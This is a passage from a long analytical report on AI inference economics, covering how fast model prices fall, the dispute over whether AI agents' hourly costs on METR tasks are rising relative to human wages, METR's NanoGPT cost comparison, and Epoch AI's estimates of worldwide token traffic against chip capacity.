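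*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the company CatalystNeuro, reports an even faster average decline in cost. It uses Artificial Analysis's figures for cost per task and concludes that a given level of performance costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier.

Zhu's results seem to contradict all of these, since 2.1× a year is far below 13× and the price per task didn't fall. Most of the disagreement probably comes from the studies' different assumptions about the buyer.

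| Study | What it follows | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Posted price per token of the same model | 1.1× |
| Zhu, quality-adjusted | Posted price per token at constant quality, across the market | 2.1× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all models | Cost of a given GPQA score, across all models tested | 3.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier | Cost of a given score among the most economical models | about 5× to 10× |
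| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 13× |

A provider rarely lowers the price of a model it already sells, so a customer who never switches saves almost nothing. (Statistical agencies measure software prices by the method in the first row, which Zhu calculates misses 87% of the quality-adjusted decline.) A customer who checks every few months for the cheapest model that can do the job saves the most. Roodman and Bye's rate is therefore better evidence of what the technology makes possible, while Zhu's is better evidence of what the market as a whole charges. The two rates also cover different periods and benchmarks, so switching may not explain the entire gap.

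### Why the best answers still cost more

Gundlach and colleagues found on the same three benchmarks that the cost of running the best-scoring model at the time rose 3× to 18× a year, even as the cost of reaching a given score fell. They attribute the rise to frontier models becoming larger and reasoning for longer. The range is based on only seven models that set a record on GPQA during the period and only five on each of the other two benchmarks.

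These findings are compatible because they compare different pairs of answers. Suppose last year's best score cost $1 per question. If the price of a fixed score falls tenfold, that same score costs $0.10 today. If the price of the best score triples, today's best score costs $3, which is 30 times the price of matching last year's best score today.

The full ranges, a fall of 5× to 10× and a rise of 3× to 18×, put that ratio between 15 and 180. This is the premium a customer pays for using the best model instead of one that matches the best model of a year ago. If extra tokens bring diminishing returns, as MIRI found, the premium should be high, because the last few points of a score take a disproportionate amount of reasoning. In an extreme case in late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

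To estimate how much of the progress in scores came from spending more on each answer, Gundlach and colleagues fitted the yearly rise in scores twice for the most economical models, once ignoring cost and once holding it constant. The table converts their results into the one-year change in a score that starts at 50%.

| Benchmark | Score after a year | Score after a year at constant cost |
|---|---|---|
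| GPQA Diamond | 79% | 66% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75% | 71% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 93% | 90% |

On GPQA, about half of the progress (measured in logits) coincided with higher spending. On mathematics and software, most of the progress would have happened on a fixed budget. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning (RL) helped most in those two areas without directly raising inference costs. This is hard to reconcile with Ord's argument that RL works largely by making longer outputs useful. Both could be right if cheaper models quickly learned to reason well too, so that the extra tokens cost little by the time they appeared in the data.

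For the same reason, Epoch AI disputes Ord's conclusion that long reasoning will be a lasting economic burden. In its hypothetical example, a task that only one new model can do costs $50,000. If prices fell tenfold a year, the task would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch AI adds that the decline may slow, because models below a certain size probably can't be capable general agents, however well developers train them.

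Users have mostly chosen better answers over cheaper ones. The average cost of running SWE-bench stayed roughly flat over the period and the cost of running GPQA rose, even though reaching any given score became much cheaper.

### What benchmark questions leave out

Benchmark questions usually have short, checkable answers because testers need to grade them, and reasoning helps most on such questions. When Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts, it found essentially no improvement on about 10% of benchmarks. The reasoning models also seemed to gain little on tests of creative writing and of guessing where a photo was taken, and OpenAI reportedly found minimal gains from o1-preview in personal writing and editing. A person who leaves reasoning on while drafting an email may pay for many extra tokens without getting better text.

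Exam questions are also a poor measure of how models handle easy requests. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces YapBench, a test made up of prompts that a short reply can fully answer. For each prompt, it measures how much longer the model's reply is than the shortest one that raters still judge correct, clear and sufficient. Extra length may be useful on a hard mathematics problem, but on these prompts it is mostly waste that the user still pays for.

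Scores can also overstate quality, because a model that saw the test questions during training may do better on a benchmark than in ordinary work. The price of real ability then falls more slowly than the price of a score. Zhu tested how much this could matter by removing benchmarks with signs of contamination. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the yearly fall in price moved by 0.49 log points. Depending on the direction, the 2.1× fall would become either 1.3× or 3.4×. A quality-adjusted price depends on the distances between models, which can change a lot even when their ranking barely does.

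Another objection, which Nils Lehr raised in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, is that AI companies have been making large losses, so investor subsidies may account for some of the decline in prices. But a subsidy that covers a constant share of the cost can't explain a continuing decline. If companies always charged half of what an answer cost them, prices would fall at the same rate as costs. For subsidies alone to explain even a twofold yearly decline, the share of the cost that customers pay would have to halve every year.

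The largest difference between benchmarks and ordinary use may be in the input. A GPQA question is short, so nearly all of its cost comes from the answer. In software work, a model reads files, runs programs and rereads its earlier steps. Providers charge a reduced rate for "cached" input, which the model has already processed. Gundlach and colleagues could ignore cached tokens on GPQA, where there were about one-twentieth as many of them as other tokens and each cost about one-tenth as much. On SWE-bench, cached tokens made up a significant part of the cost. The number of tokens in an answer is therefore a good guide to cost for exam questions but not for long tasks.

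## The dispute over what AI agents cost on longer tasks

Most public data on the cost of long tasks comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, and two analyses of it disagree. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published in December 2025, argues that agents are getting more expensive relative to human workers as they take on longer tasks. A 2026 reply, posted on the forum LessWrong and the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, finds that successful work by the best agents costs about 3% of what a person would charge, and that this share isn't rising.

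### How METR measures the length of a task

METR describes a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, not the time the agent takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds, and one of the longest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times professionals took when they succeeded. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

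Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's horizon, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is 50%. Every task in the suite affects h, including tasks much longer than the horizon, and this matters for the cost dispute.

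Time horizons doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. METR has since added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, an article on the update, puts the newer rate at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks as a group, not on each one. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

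METR measures the best a model can do regardless of cost, so it gives agents more tokens than they are likely to need. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, although the benefit was modest beyond 5 million. An agent that is stuck can keep using tokens until it reaches the limit, so the total bill depends partly on the limit METR sets. Ord asked METR for its cost data and learned that this total was sometimes just enough to reach a model's best performance and sometimes many times more than necessary. Dividing METR's bill by the number of tasks therefore wouldn't give the minimum cost of the result.

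### Ord's hourly costs

Ord instead used a chart, published with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, that shows the horizon each model reaches at different costs per task. METR ran each model with one large budget. To find the horizon at $5, for example, it counted every attempt that had not finished within $5 as a failure and refitted the success curve.

Ord divides the cost per task by the horizon to get an "hourly" cost, which is the price of an agent doing what takes a person an hour. When both axes of the chart are logarithmic, points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, because a task twice as long costs twice as much at a constant rate. He used these lines to mark two points on each model's curve:

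- The *sweet spot* is where the lowest line of constant hourly cost just touches the curve. No other budget gives a lower hourly cost.
- The *saturation point* is where the slope has fallen to one-tenth, so that spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord concedes that one-tenth is arbitrary, but it roughly matches where the curves seem to flatten.

(Ord also describes the sweet spot as the point where marginal returns start to diminish. Strictly, that happens earlier. At the sweet spot, the next dollar buys as much extra horizon as the average dollar so far.)

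The last column below multiplies his hourly costs by the horizon.

| | Hourly cost | Budget per task |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer, at best | $120 | |
| Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sweet spots | $0.40 | |
| Grok 4, start of final plateau | $13 | |
| o3, sweet spot | $40 | |
| o3, full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |
| GPT-5, horizon of 45 minutes | $13 | about $10 |
| GPT-5, horizon of 2 hours | $120 | $240 |

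GPT-5 needed a budget about 25 times as large to reach a horizon 2.7 times as long, so over that range, spending ten times as much only about doubled the horizon.

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both their sweet spots and their saturation points. Ord considered this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending on inference was driving part of METR's trend. If he is right, agents will be able to do a task long before anyone can afford to use them for it, and the delay will grow.

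He acknowledged that the chart covered few models and that he had neither plotted hourly cost against release date nor fitted a trend line. Plotting by release date would have weakened the pattern, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024 and Grok 4 in July 2025, yet their sweet spots cost the same. Some curves also jump at the end because METR's software reminds an agent to submit its answer when its tokens have nearly run out. Such an agent may have been making progress that the flat part of its curve doesn't show.

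The high costs of OpenAI's models also puzzled Ord. METR had estimated them from data for o1, an older and expensive model, and he suspected the true costs were several times lower. If they were five times lower, o3 would cost $70 an hour at its full horizon and GPT-5 would cost $24, both well below the human wage. He described his result more cautiously in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in early 2026, calling it "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

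### Larger tasks or more spending on the same work

Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, pointed out that an agent's bill can rise because its tasks are larger or because it costs more relative to a person doing the same work. Suppose an agent does a one-hour job for $6, when a person would charge $120. If a later model does a ten-hour job for $60, the bill is ten times higher but still 5% of the human price. If the later model needs $600 for that job, the bill is half the human price, and further increases like that would make the agent more expensive than the person. Greenblatt calls only the second case inference scaling.

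There are good reasons to expect the first kind of increase. In AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), David Rein of METR said that one intuition behind task length is the number of actions a task requires. A larger program requires more code, whether a person or an agent writes it. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but he illustrated the argument with invented data.

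Ord replied that METR's curves start out even better than Greenblatt had assumed. At small budgets, some models' horizons seem to grow with the fifth power of spending, so doubling the budget would make the horizon 32 times as long. But he noted that the curves of OpenAI's reasoning models cross, so a newer model isn't always the cheaper way to reach a given horizon. Even when a new model is better at every budget, its sweet spot can have a higher hourly cost than the old model's.

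Greenblatt replied that METR's curves show what an agent had finished when METR stopped counting, not the best it could do with a small budget. An agent that expects millions of tokens may explore for a long time before writing anything down, while one that knew it had $5 might start writing immediately. Ord accepted this. In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) makes the same distinction and recommends telling agents their budget in advance, but adds that nobody knows how much difference this makes. Ord's chart therefore probably understates what agents can do with small budgets.

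### The 2026 reply

The reply, which its author linked to in a comment on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, uses METR's records of individual attempts instead of the chart. Its main measure is the cost ratio, the cost of an agent's tokens in a successful attempt divided by the cost of a person doing the same task. For each model, it reports the median ratio across successful attempts at tasks about 0.8 to 1.3 times as long as the model's 50% horizon. This median is roughly 3% for current frontier models, and it has not risen as horizons have grown from minutes to hours.

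A second test estimates how fast horizons would have grown if companies had refused to pay more than a fixed fraction of what a human would charge. The "affordable" horizon is the longest task on which an agent has at least a 50% chance of both succeeding and staying within that cap. If an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks of some length, and 90% of those successes stay within the cap, the combined chance is 54% and that length counts as affordable.

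Since 2024, affordable horizons have doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, or grown 12-fold to 16-fold a year. The rate was about the same with no cap as with a cap of 1/32 of the human cost. Some models failed to meet the strictest caps, so those trends rest on fewer models. This is still the strongest result in the reply, because a tight cap should have slowed the growth considerably if agents had reached longer horizons mainly by spending more per hour of human work.

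Even if agents cost a constant fraction of what humans do, the cost per task rises with the task's length. At 3% of a human rate of $120 an hour, a two-hour task costs $7.20 and a 20-hour task costs $72. If horizons grow tenfold a year, the cost of a task at the horizon also grows tenfold a year. Ord and his critics therefore agree that the most capable agents will use increasing amounts of computation per task, but disagree about whether customers will still find them cheap.

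### Why the two methods disagree about GPT-5

GPT-5's successful attempts at one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, according to the reply. GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a time horizon of one to two hours under Ord's method.

Both figures can be correct, because the budget caps spending on each task in the suite. Once the cap is high enough for most short tasks, raising it further mainly helps the agent finish long ones. Those extra successes move the fitted curve to the right, so the horizon grows even though results on the shorter tasks haven't changed. In the reply's reconstruction, tasks of 4 to 16 hours account for most of GPT-5's improvement once the cap exceeds $10.

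A hypothetical example shows how this affects the hourly rate. Suppose an agent completes 90-minute tasks for $1.50 each and some eight-hour tasks for $12 each. With a cap of $2 per task, only the 90-minute successes count, and the fitted horizon might be one hour. With a cap of $12, the eight-hour successes also count, and the horizon might rise to two hours. Ord's method divides $12 by two hours and gets $6 an hour, but no successful task cost more than $1.50 per hour of human work.

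The reply describes GPT-5's rate as, in effect, the price of a four-hour task divided by a 1.6-hour horizon. That mismatch alone would inflate the rate 2.5-fold. But $10 is almost eight times $1.29, so something else must account for another factor of about three. The likely reason is that the median describes a typical success, while a $10 cap has to cover the expensive ones and isn't spent in full each time.

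Across the models in the reply, Ord's method gives rates 9 to 64 times higher than the median hourly cost of successful tasks near the horizon. Because the size of this error varies sevenfold between models, it could easily create or hide a trend, especially in a chart with so few models. If the error were the same factor for every model, it would leave the trend intact.

The choice of method explains only part of the gap for GPT-5. Ord's estimate of $120 an hour at a two-hour horizon implies a budget of $240. With the reply's data, his method gives about $10. Most of that difference probably comes from METR's use of o1's costs for GPT-5, though METR had also updated its measurements in the meantime. Ord's doubts about OpenAI's prices were therefore well founded, and the comparison between GPT-5 and a human engineer's wage should be dropped.

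### How well the 3% figure holds up

The reply's main figure leaves out failed attempts, which are common at a 50% horizon. METR's review describes cost-of-pass, which divides the average cost of an attempt by the probability of success. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on 90-minute tasks for $1.29 and spends the full $10 whenever it fails. An average attempt then costs about $5.65 and a success costs $11.29, nearly nine times the $1.29 median. A person paid $120 an hour would charge $180, so the agent would still cost about 6% as much.

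The reply also reports the ratios with failures included. They rise for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spent heavily on failed attempts, and hardly change for most other models. But cost-of-pass assumes that an agent that fails will eventually succeed if it keeps trying. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of tasks near its horizon, and for those the customer has to pay for the agent and then for a person to do the work.

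Someone also has to check which attempts succeeded. METR's tasks come with automatic scoring, which most real work lacks. If an engineer at $120 an hour needed 30 minutes to check each attempt, and half the attempts failed, checking would cost $120 per success. That is two-thirds of the cost of having the engineer do a 90-minute task, and far more than the cost of the tokens. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

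Even the tasks that agents complete may not be typical, because agents probably succeed on the ones that are easy for them, and those tend to be cheap. The cost ratio in the reply's data falls as tasks get longer, which its author attributes to this selection and not to greater efficiency. Selection is less of a problem when comparing models, since each model succeeds on about half of the tasks near its own horizon. The evidence that agents' costs haven't risen relative to human labour is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are 3% of human costs.

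There are also few tasks to compare. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 between one and four hours long in the data behind METR's 2025 results. If these were evenly spread, the reply's selection around a two-hour horizon would contain about five. METR's newer suite has more long tasks, but METR still considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so nobody yet knows the cost ratio for a task that takes a person a week.

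The prices are estimates too. For most models, METR's data give only the total token count per attempt, without separating input from output. The reply multiplies this total by the average of the input and output prices on OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models. Most of an agent's tokens are probably input, which is cheaper, so this method is likely to overestimate the cost. OpenRouter's price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also twice what Anthropic charged. Correcting these errors would lower the 3%.

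Differences in software are harder to correct for. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and manages its steps. METR has used several scaffolds. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a missing option in OpenAI's interface made the scaffold use more tokens per action, and METR warns that comparing token counts between models can be misleading. But scaffold differences could hide a real increase in cost ratios only if scaffolds had become several times more economical over the same period. That is possible, but the reply's author thinks it is unlikely.

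The cost of human labor may be the largest uncertainty. METR times people who have never seen the project, but an employee who knows it can be much faster. When Kwa and colleagues tested real issues from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If both earned the same hourly wage, an agent that cost 3% as much as a contractor would cost 15% to 54% as much as a maintainer. The cost of checking the agent's work could easily eliminate the remaining savings.

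The reply has better evidence on the trend. Ord commented on a draft of it but doesn't seem to have published an answer. Testing his broader concern, that the most an agent can do may not be worth paying for, would require data on what happens when an agent keeps spending.

### METR's direct comparison with human spending

METR (2026) published a test of that kind in July. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Contributors had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to about 86 seconds. METR started six agents from that record and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of chips for experiments.

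To estimate what people would have achieved with the same money, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each past improvement. METR settled on about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same gain. The agent is the better buy only below that amount.

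Claude Opus 4.8 had an expenditure horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 had one of $2,300. The older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent improvements disappeared when METR measured them again.

By the end of its run, Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster. People would have charged about $3,750 for the same speedup, so if the agent spent the full $10,000, it cost 2.7 times as much. This supports Ord's view that a model becomes a poor bargain when its user pushes it far enough. But newer models stayed competitive up to much larger budgets than older ones, the opposite of what he feared would happen over time.

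These results depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon | GPT-5.5's expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the $2,500 assumption changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. METR thinks that figure is probably too low, since it leaves out earlier research and time spent thinking about ideas, and a higher one would favour the agents. But the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, because some of the changes were too closely fitted to the contest's exact target.

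Experiments on rented chips also cost more than tokens, making up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. On a $10,000 run, the tokens would have cost only $1,000 to $3,000. The experiments' share was high partly because METR gave the agents continuous access to 32 chips, which the agents probably used inefficiently. The human contributors mostly experimented on a single chip, and the two METR interviewed had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records combined. For this kind of research, an agent's price per token may therefore matter less than how many experiments it needs to find an improvement.

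## Tokens served worldwide and the capacity to serve them

A cheap agent is little use if the provider has no free chips to run it. How close the world is to such a shortage depends on how many tokens people want and how many the world's chips can produce. Companies publish rough figures for their traffic, and Epoch AI has modelled the capacity.

### How many tokens providers process

In May 2026, Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across all its platforms. Exponential View, a research newsletter, put the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, which is about 5 billion per second, or four times Google's traffic. Epoch AI cites both figures in its article on the compute crunch and says each had been growing by around 10× a year.

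Tenfold annual growth looks too high for Google. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* puts the company's monthly total at 980 trillion tokens in June 2025 and 1.3 quadrillion that October. The May 2026 rate works out to 3.1 quadrillion a month, so traffic grew 3.2-fold in eleven months, or about 3.5× a year. Tenfold growth over the full year would require a total of only 310 trillion in May 2025, a third of the June figure. Traffic was rising very fast at that time (the June figure was more than double an earlier one), but it has grown much more slowly since.

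Google's latest figures cover only its API, which other companies use to run Google's models in their own software. The table uses the quarterly numbers that Rijo (2026) collected in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

| Quarter | Tokens per minute | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 7 billion | 117 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | over 10 billion | over 167 million |
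| First quarter of 2026 | 16 billion | 267 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 22 billion | 367 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | nearly 32 billion | about 530 million |

Google's API traffic grew about 4.6× in a year. In May 2026 it made up between a fifth and a third of Google's total traffic, so its growth is weak evidence about the rest, such as the AI summaries in Google Search.

These are tokens served, which may be fewer than customers wanted. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive said "we continue to be supply constrained" (Pichai, 2026). When a provider is short of chips, its traffic can grow only as fast as its capacity and efficiency allow, even if demand grows faster.

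OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, publishes more detail about much less traffic. *The State of AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, puts it at just over 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, compared with 8.6 trillion for OpenAI's API that October and about 10 trillion for Google's. Exponential View estimates about 440 trillion a day worldwide, so OpenRouter's share was around 0.2%. Its customers are developers who want access to many models, and their habits may not be typical.

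### What the totals mix together

Most tokens are input. The average OpenRouter request has about 6,000 tokens in the prompt and about 800 in the answer. Google's total of 1.2 billion tokens per second very likely includes both. If it had eight input tokens for every output token, only about 130 million of the tokens per second would be output.

Longer prompts can raise the total number of tokens served even if models write no more than before. NVIDIA, citing OpenRouter's data, reports that the average prompt has grown about fourfold and that a single agent request uses 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat. More reasoning is harder to see in the total. If reasoning lengthened the output of a request with 8,000 input tokens from 1,000 to 15,000 tokens, output would rise 15-fold but the total only 2.6-fold.

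Agents also send the same text many times. In the coding sessions used for Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, a hardware benchmark, the context grows with every turn and can exceed 100,000 tokens. The chips keep earlier turns in a cache and process only the new text. Suppose a session has 50 turns and each adds 2,000 tokens. The final context is 100,000 tokens, but the model receives 2.55 million input tokens over the session because each turn resends everything before it. About 96% of those tokens are repeats. A provider that counts cached input would report about 25 times as many input tokens for this session as one that counts only new text.

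The totals also combine tokens from large and small models. If a provider moves its users to smaller models, its token count can rise while its chips do no more work. The Decoder argues that Google's total mostly reflects computing effort and not practical value, but the total is only a rough guide even to computing effort.

Growth in traffic comes from both more users and more tokens per user. Monthly users of Google's Gemini app grew 54% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI, the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at API prices, was recently doubling about every month. The number of researchers can't have grown nearly that fast, so most of the increase must have come from greater use per researcher.

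### Epoch AI's model of capacity

Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot that is about as capable as GPT-5. The estimate covers the 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips that existed at the end of 2025, which provided about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia connects these chips in racks of 72, and each rack serves many users at once.

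At every stage, the chips do arithmetic and move data in and out of memory. They can do both at once, so the slower of the two determines how long the stage takes. The table gives the times in milliseconds for one GB200 rack serving B users, each with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer.

| Stage | Arithmetic | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompts (prefill) | 1 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
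| Writing the answers (decoding) | 0.3 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

With 100 users, reading the prompts takes 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and about 1 millisecond of data movement, so computing speed is the limit. Writing the answers takes 30 milliseconds of arithmetic and 918 milliseconds of data movement, so the limit is memory bandwidth.

To write the output, the rack has to load the model's 500 gigabytes of weights once for each of the 1,000 tokens. Its memory can deliver 576 terabytes per second, so each load takes 0.87 milliseconds. For each token, the chips also have to read every user's cache of intermediate results, which accounts for the 0.5 × B.

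Providers can overlap the two stages by using the idle arithmetic units to read the next prompts while memory is busy with writing output. Adding users raises the rack's total output up to about 870 users, because they share each load of the weights. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and more users slow each other down without raising total output.

Another technique, speculative decoding, reduces the number of times the chips have to load the weights. A small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. This can triple the speed of generating output but doesn't speed up processing the input, so the overall gain is about 1.6× to 2×.

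In theory, a GB200 rack could then generate slightly over 600,000 tokens per second. Epoch AI adjusted this figure using 111 test runs of an earlier Kimi model, taken from InferenceX, a public set of inference measurements. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, which lowers the estimate to 400,000 tokens per second. The largest test used far fewer chips than the 72 in a full rack, so this estimate is an extrapolation.

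About 26,000 GB200 racks at that speed would produce 10.6 billion output tokens per second. With the GB300s, the total is about 20 billion.

### Why long prompts reduce capacity

The figure of 20 billion output tokens per second is for prompts of 8,000 tokens. With 128,000-token prompts, which represent long coding sessions, capacity falls by a factor of 40, to 500 million.

Most of the drop comes from prompts being 16 times as long while answers stay the same length. Attention adds to the drop because its arithmetic for the whole prompt grows with the square of the prompt's length. Each user's cache also grows, from about 280 megabytes to about 4 gigabytes, and the chips have to read it for every new token. Arithmetic becomes the limit at 130 users with 25,000-token prompts, compared with 870 users with 8,000-token prompts.

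Output falls 40-fold, but the total of input and output tokens falls only 2.8-fold. At eight input tokens per output token, 20 billion output tokens correspond to a total of 180 billion. At 128 input tokens per output token, 500 million output tokens correspond to a total of about 65 billion.

Epoch AI assumes that each user needs at least 35 output tokens per second. At that speed, the chips could serve at most 570 million users or agents at once with short prompts, and 14 million with the longest ones. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* a separate Epoch AI estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, but this is an upper bound and assumes that they run on cheap models.

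### Comparing traffic with capacity

On these figures, the world had plenty of capacity in May 2026. Epoch AI compares Exponential View's figure of 5 billion tokens per second with the capacity for output tokens and concludes that the chips could serve all of them, at least with short and medium prompts. If the 5 billion includes input tokens, this comparison understates the spare capacity. The capacity for input and output together is 65 to 180 billion tokens per second, which would be 13 to 35 times the traffic.

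Epoch AI expects a shortage mainly because demand seems to be growing faster than supply. If demand grows 10× a year and capacity 3.4×, the surplus shrinks 2.9-fold each year. A 13-fold surplus would then last about 2.4 years and a 35-fold surplus about 3.3 years. If demand grew only 3.5× a year, as Google's traffic has since June 2025, the surplus would hardly shrink.

Much of this surplus isn't available to users. OpenAI and Anthropic spent half or more of their compute budgets on research and development in 2025, and providers need spare chips for busy hours. The best models are also probably larger than Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5's output tokens cost 7.5 times as much as Kimi K2.6's, and Epoch AI guesses that only part of the difference is profit.

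Epoch AI also estimated potential demand if software engineers everywhere used AI as heavily as those at the largest technology companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or around a million output tokens per person per day if there were 25 input tokens for each output token. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If all those daily users matched Meta's average, they would need about 200 million output tokens per second, rising to about 4 billion if they all reached Apple's spending limit.

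The top of that range is eight times the capacity for the longest prompts. But that figure assumes engineers ordinarily spend as much as Apple's limit allows, even at employers with far less money, so it is closer to an upper bound than a forecast.

### How fast capacity is growing

In the May article, the total arithmetic speed of the world's AI chips grows 3.4× a year and their total memory bandwidth grows 4.1×. Epoch AI estimates the bandwidth by multiplying shipments of each chip by its known bandwidth. Inference needs both, so the slower-growing one, arithmetic speed, limits capacity in the long run. The modelled capacity grows about 3.4× a year for both short and long prompts.

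In November, Epoch AI published a higher figure. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that capacity for running agents had grown much faster than 8-bit computing power, which rose 2.6×. It measured capacity with the Inference Performance Index, which Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* to compare chips on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The two growth rates imply that capacity per unit of computing power rose about 1.8× in a year.

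Kimi K2.6 is an example of how such a gain is possible. Its weights take up 500 of the 640 gigabytes of memory in a standard server with eight H100s. The remaining 140 gigabytes can hold the caches of about 33 users with 128,000-token contexts. A GB200 rack has about 13 terabytes, enough for roughly 3,000 such users, or ten times as many per chip, although the newer chip's peak arithmetic speed is only about 2.5 times as high. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief* that inference can improve by much more than the increase in FLOP/s.

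The choice of workload probably explains another part of the difference between 3.4× and 4.6×. The May model treats each request as a single turn, so the chips process all 128,000 tokens from the beginning, which takes a lot of arithmetic. When an agent continues a session, most of its context is already cached, so each answer takes less arithmetic and memory matters more. SemiAnalysis, which runs InferenceX, has added coding-agent traffic to its older single-request tests to make the testing more realistic.

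Compounding 4.6× over several years would be risky. If much of the gain came from replacing eight-chip servers with 72-chip racks, it won't recur every year. The 2.6× growth in computing power is close to the recent growth in chip sales and may be a better guide to growth between such changes.

### The shortage in 2026

In May, Epoch AI wrote that a compute crunch was "near, if not already here". It expected tokens from the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller models.

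Some providers were already short of chips. In the spring, Anthropic's paying customers faced outages and usage limits at peak hours, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*. OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own usage limits, so the shortage didn't affect every laboratory equally. Companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand there will be, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much. Cautious purchasing was therefore partly responsible for Anthropic's limits. A laboratory can also run short while there are spare chips elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI together had less than a fifth of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates.

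Google's changes in October fit the prediction about everyday users. From October 9, people with free Gemini accounts could use only Flash-Lite, the lightest of the three models they had before, and consumers could use the new Gemini 4 Argon only on paid plans. But Rijo notes that Google's help pages gave no reason for the cuts, which could also have been meant to sell subscriptions.

The price of renting chips is stronger evidence of a shortage. The hourly price of an H100 rose 22% in the month to September 7, according to data from the trading platform Ornn reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026, in Korean). In October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared the prices customers paid with those providers advertised.

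| Date | Type of price | H100, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Three-year contracts | $1.30 to $1.60 |
| Early August 2026 | Ornn | $2.69 |
| September 7, 2026 | Ornn | $3.28 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Index of actual transactions | $2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Median advertised price | $3.53 |

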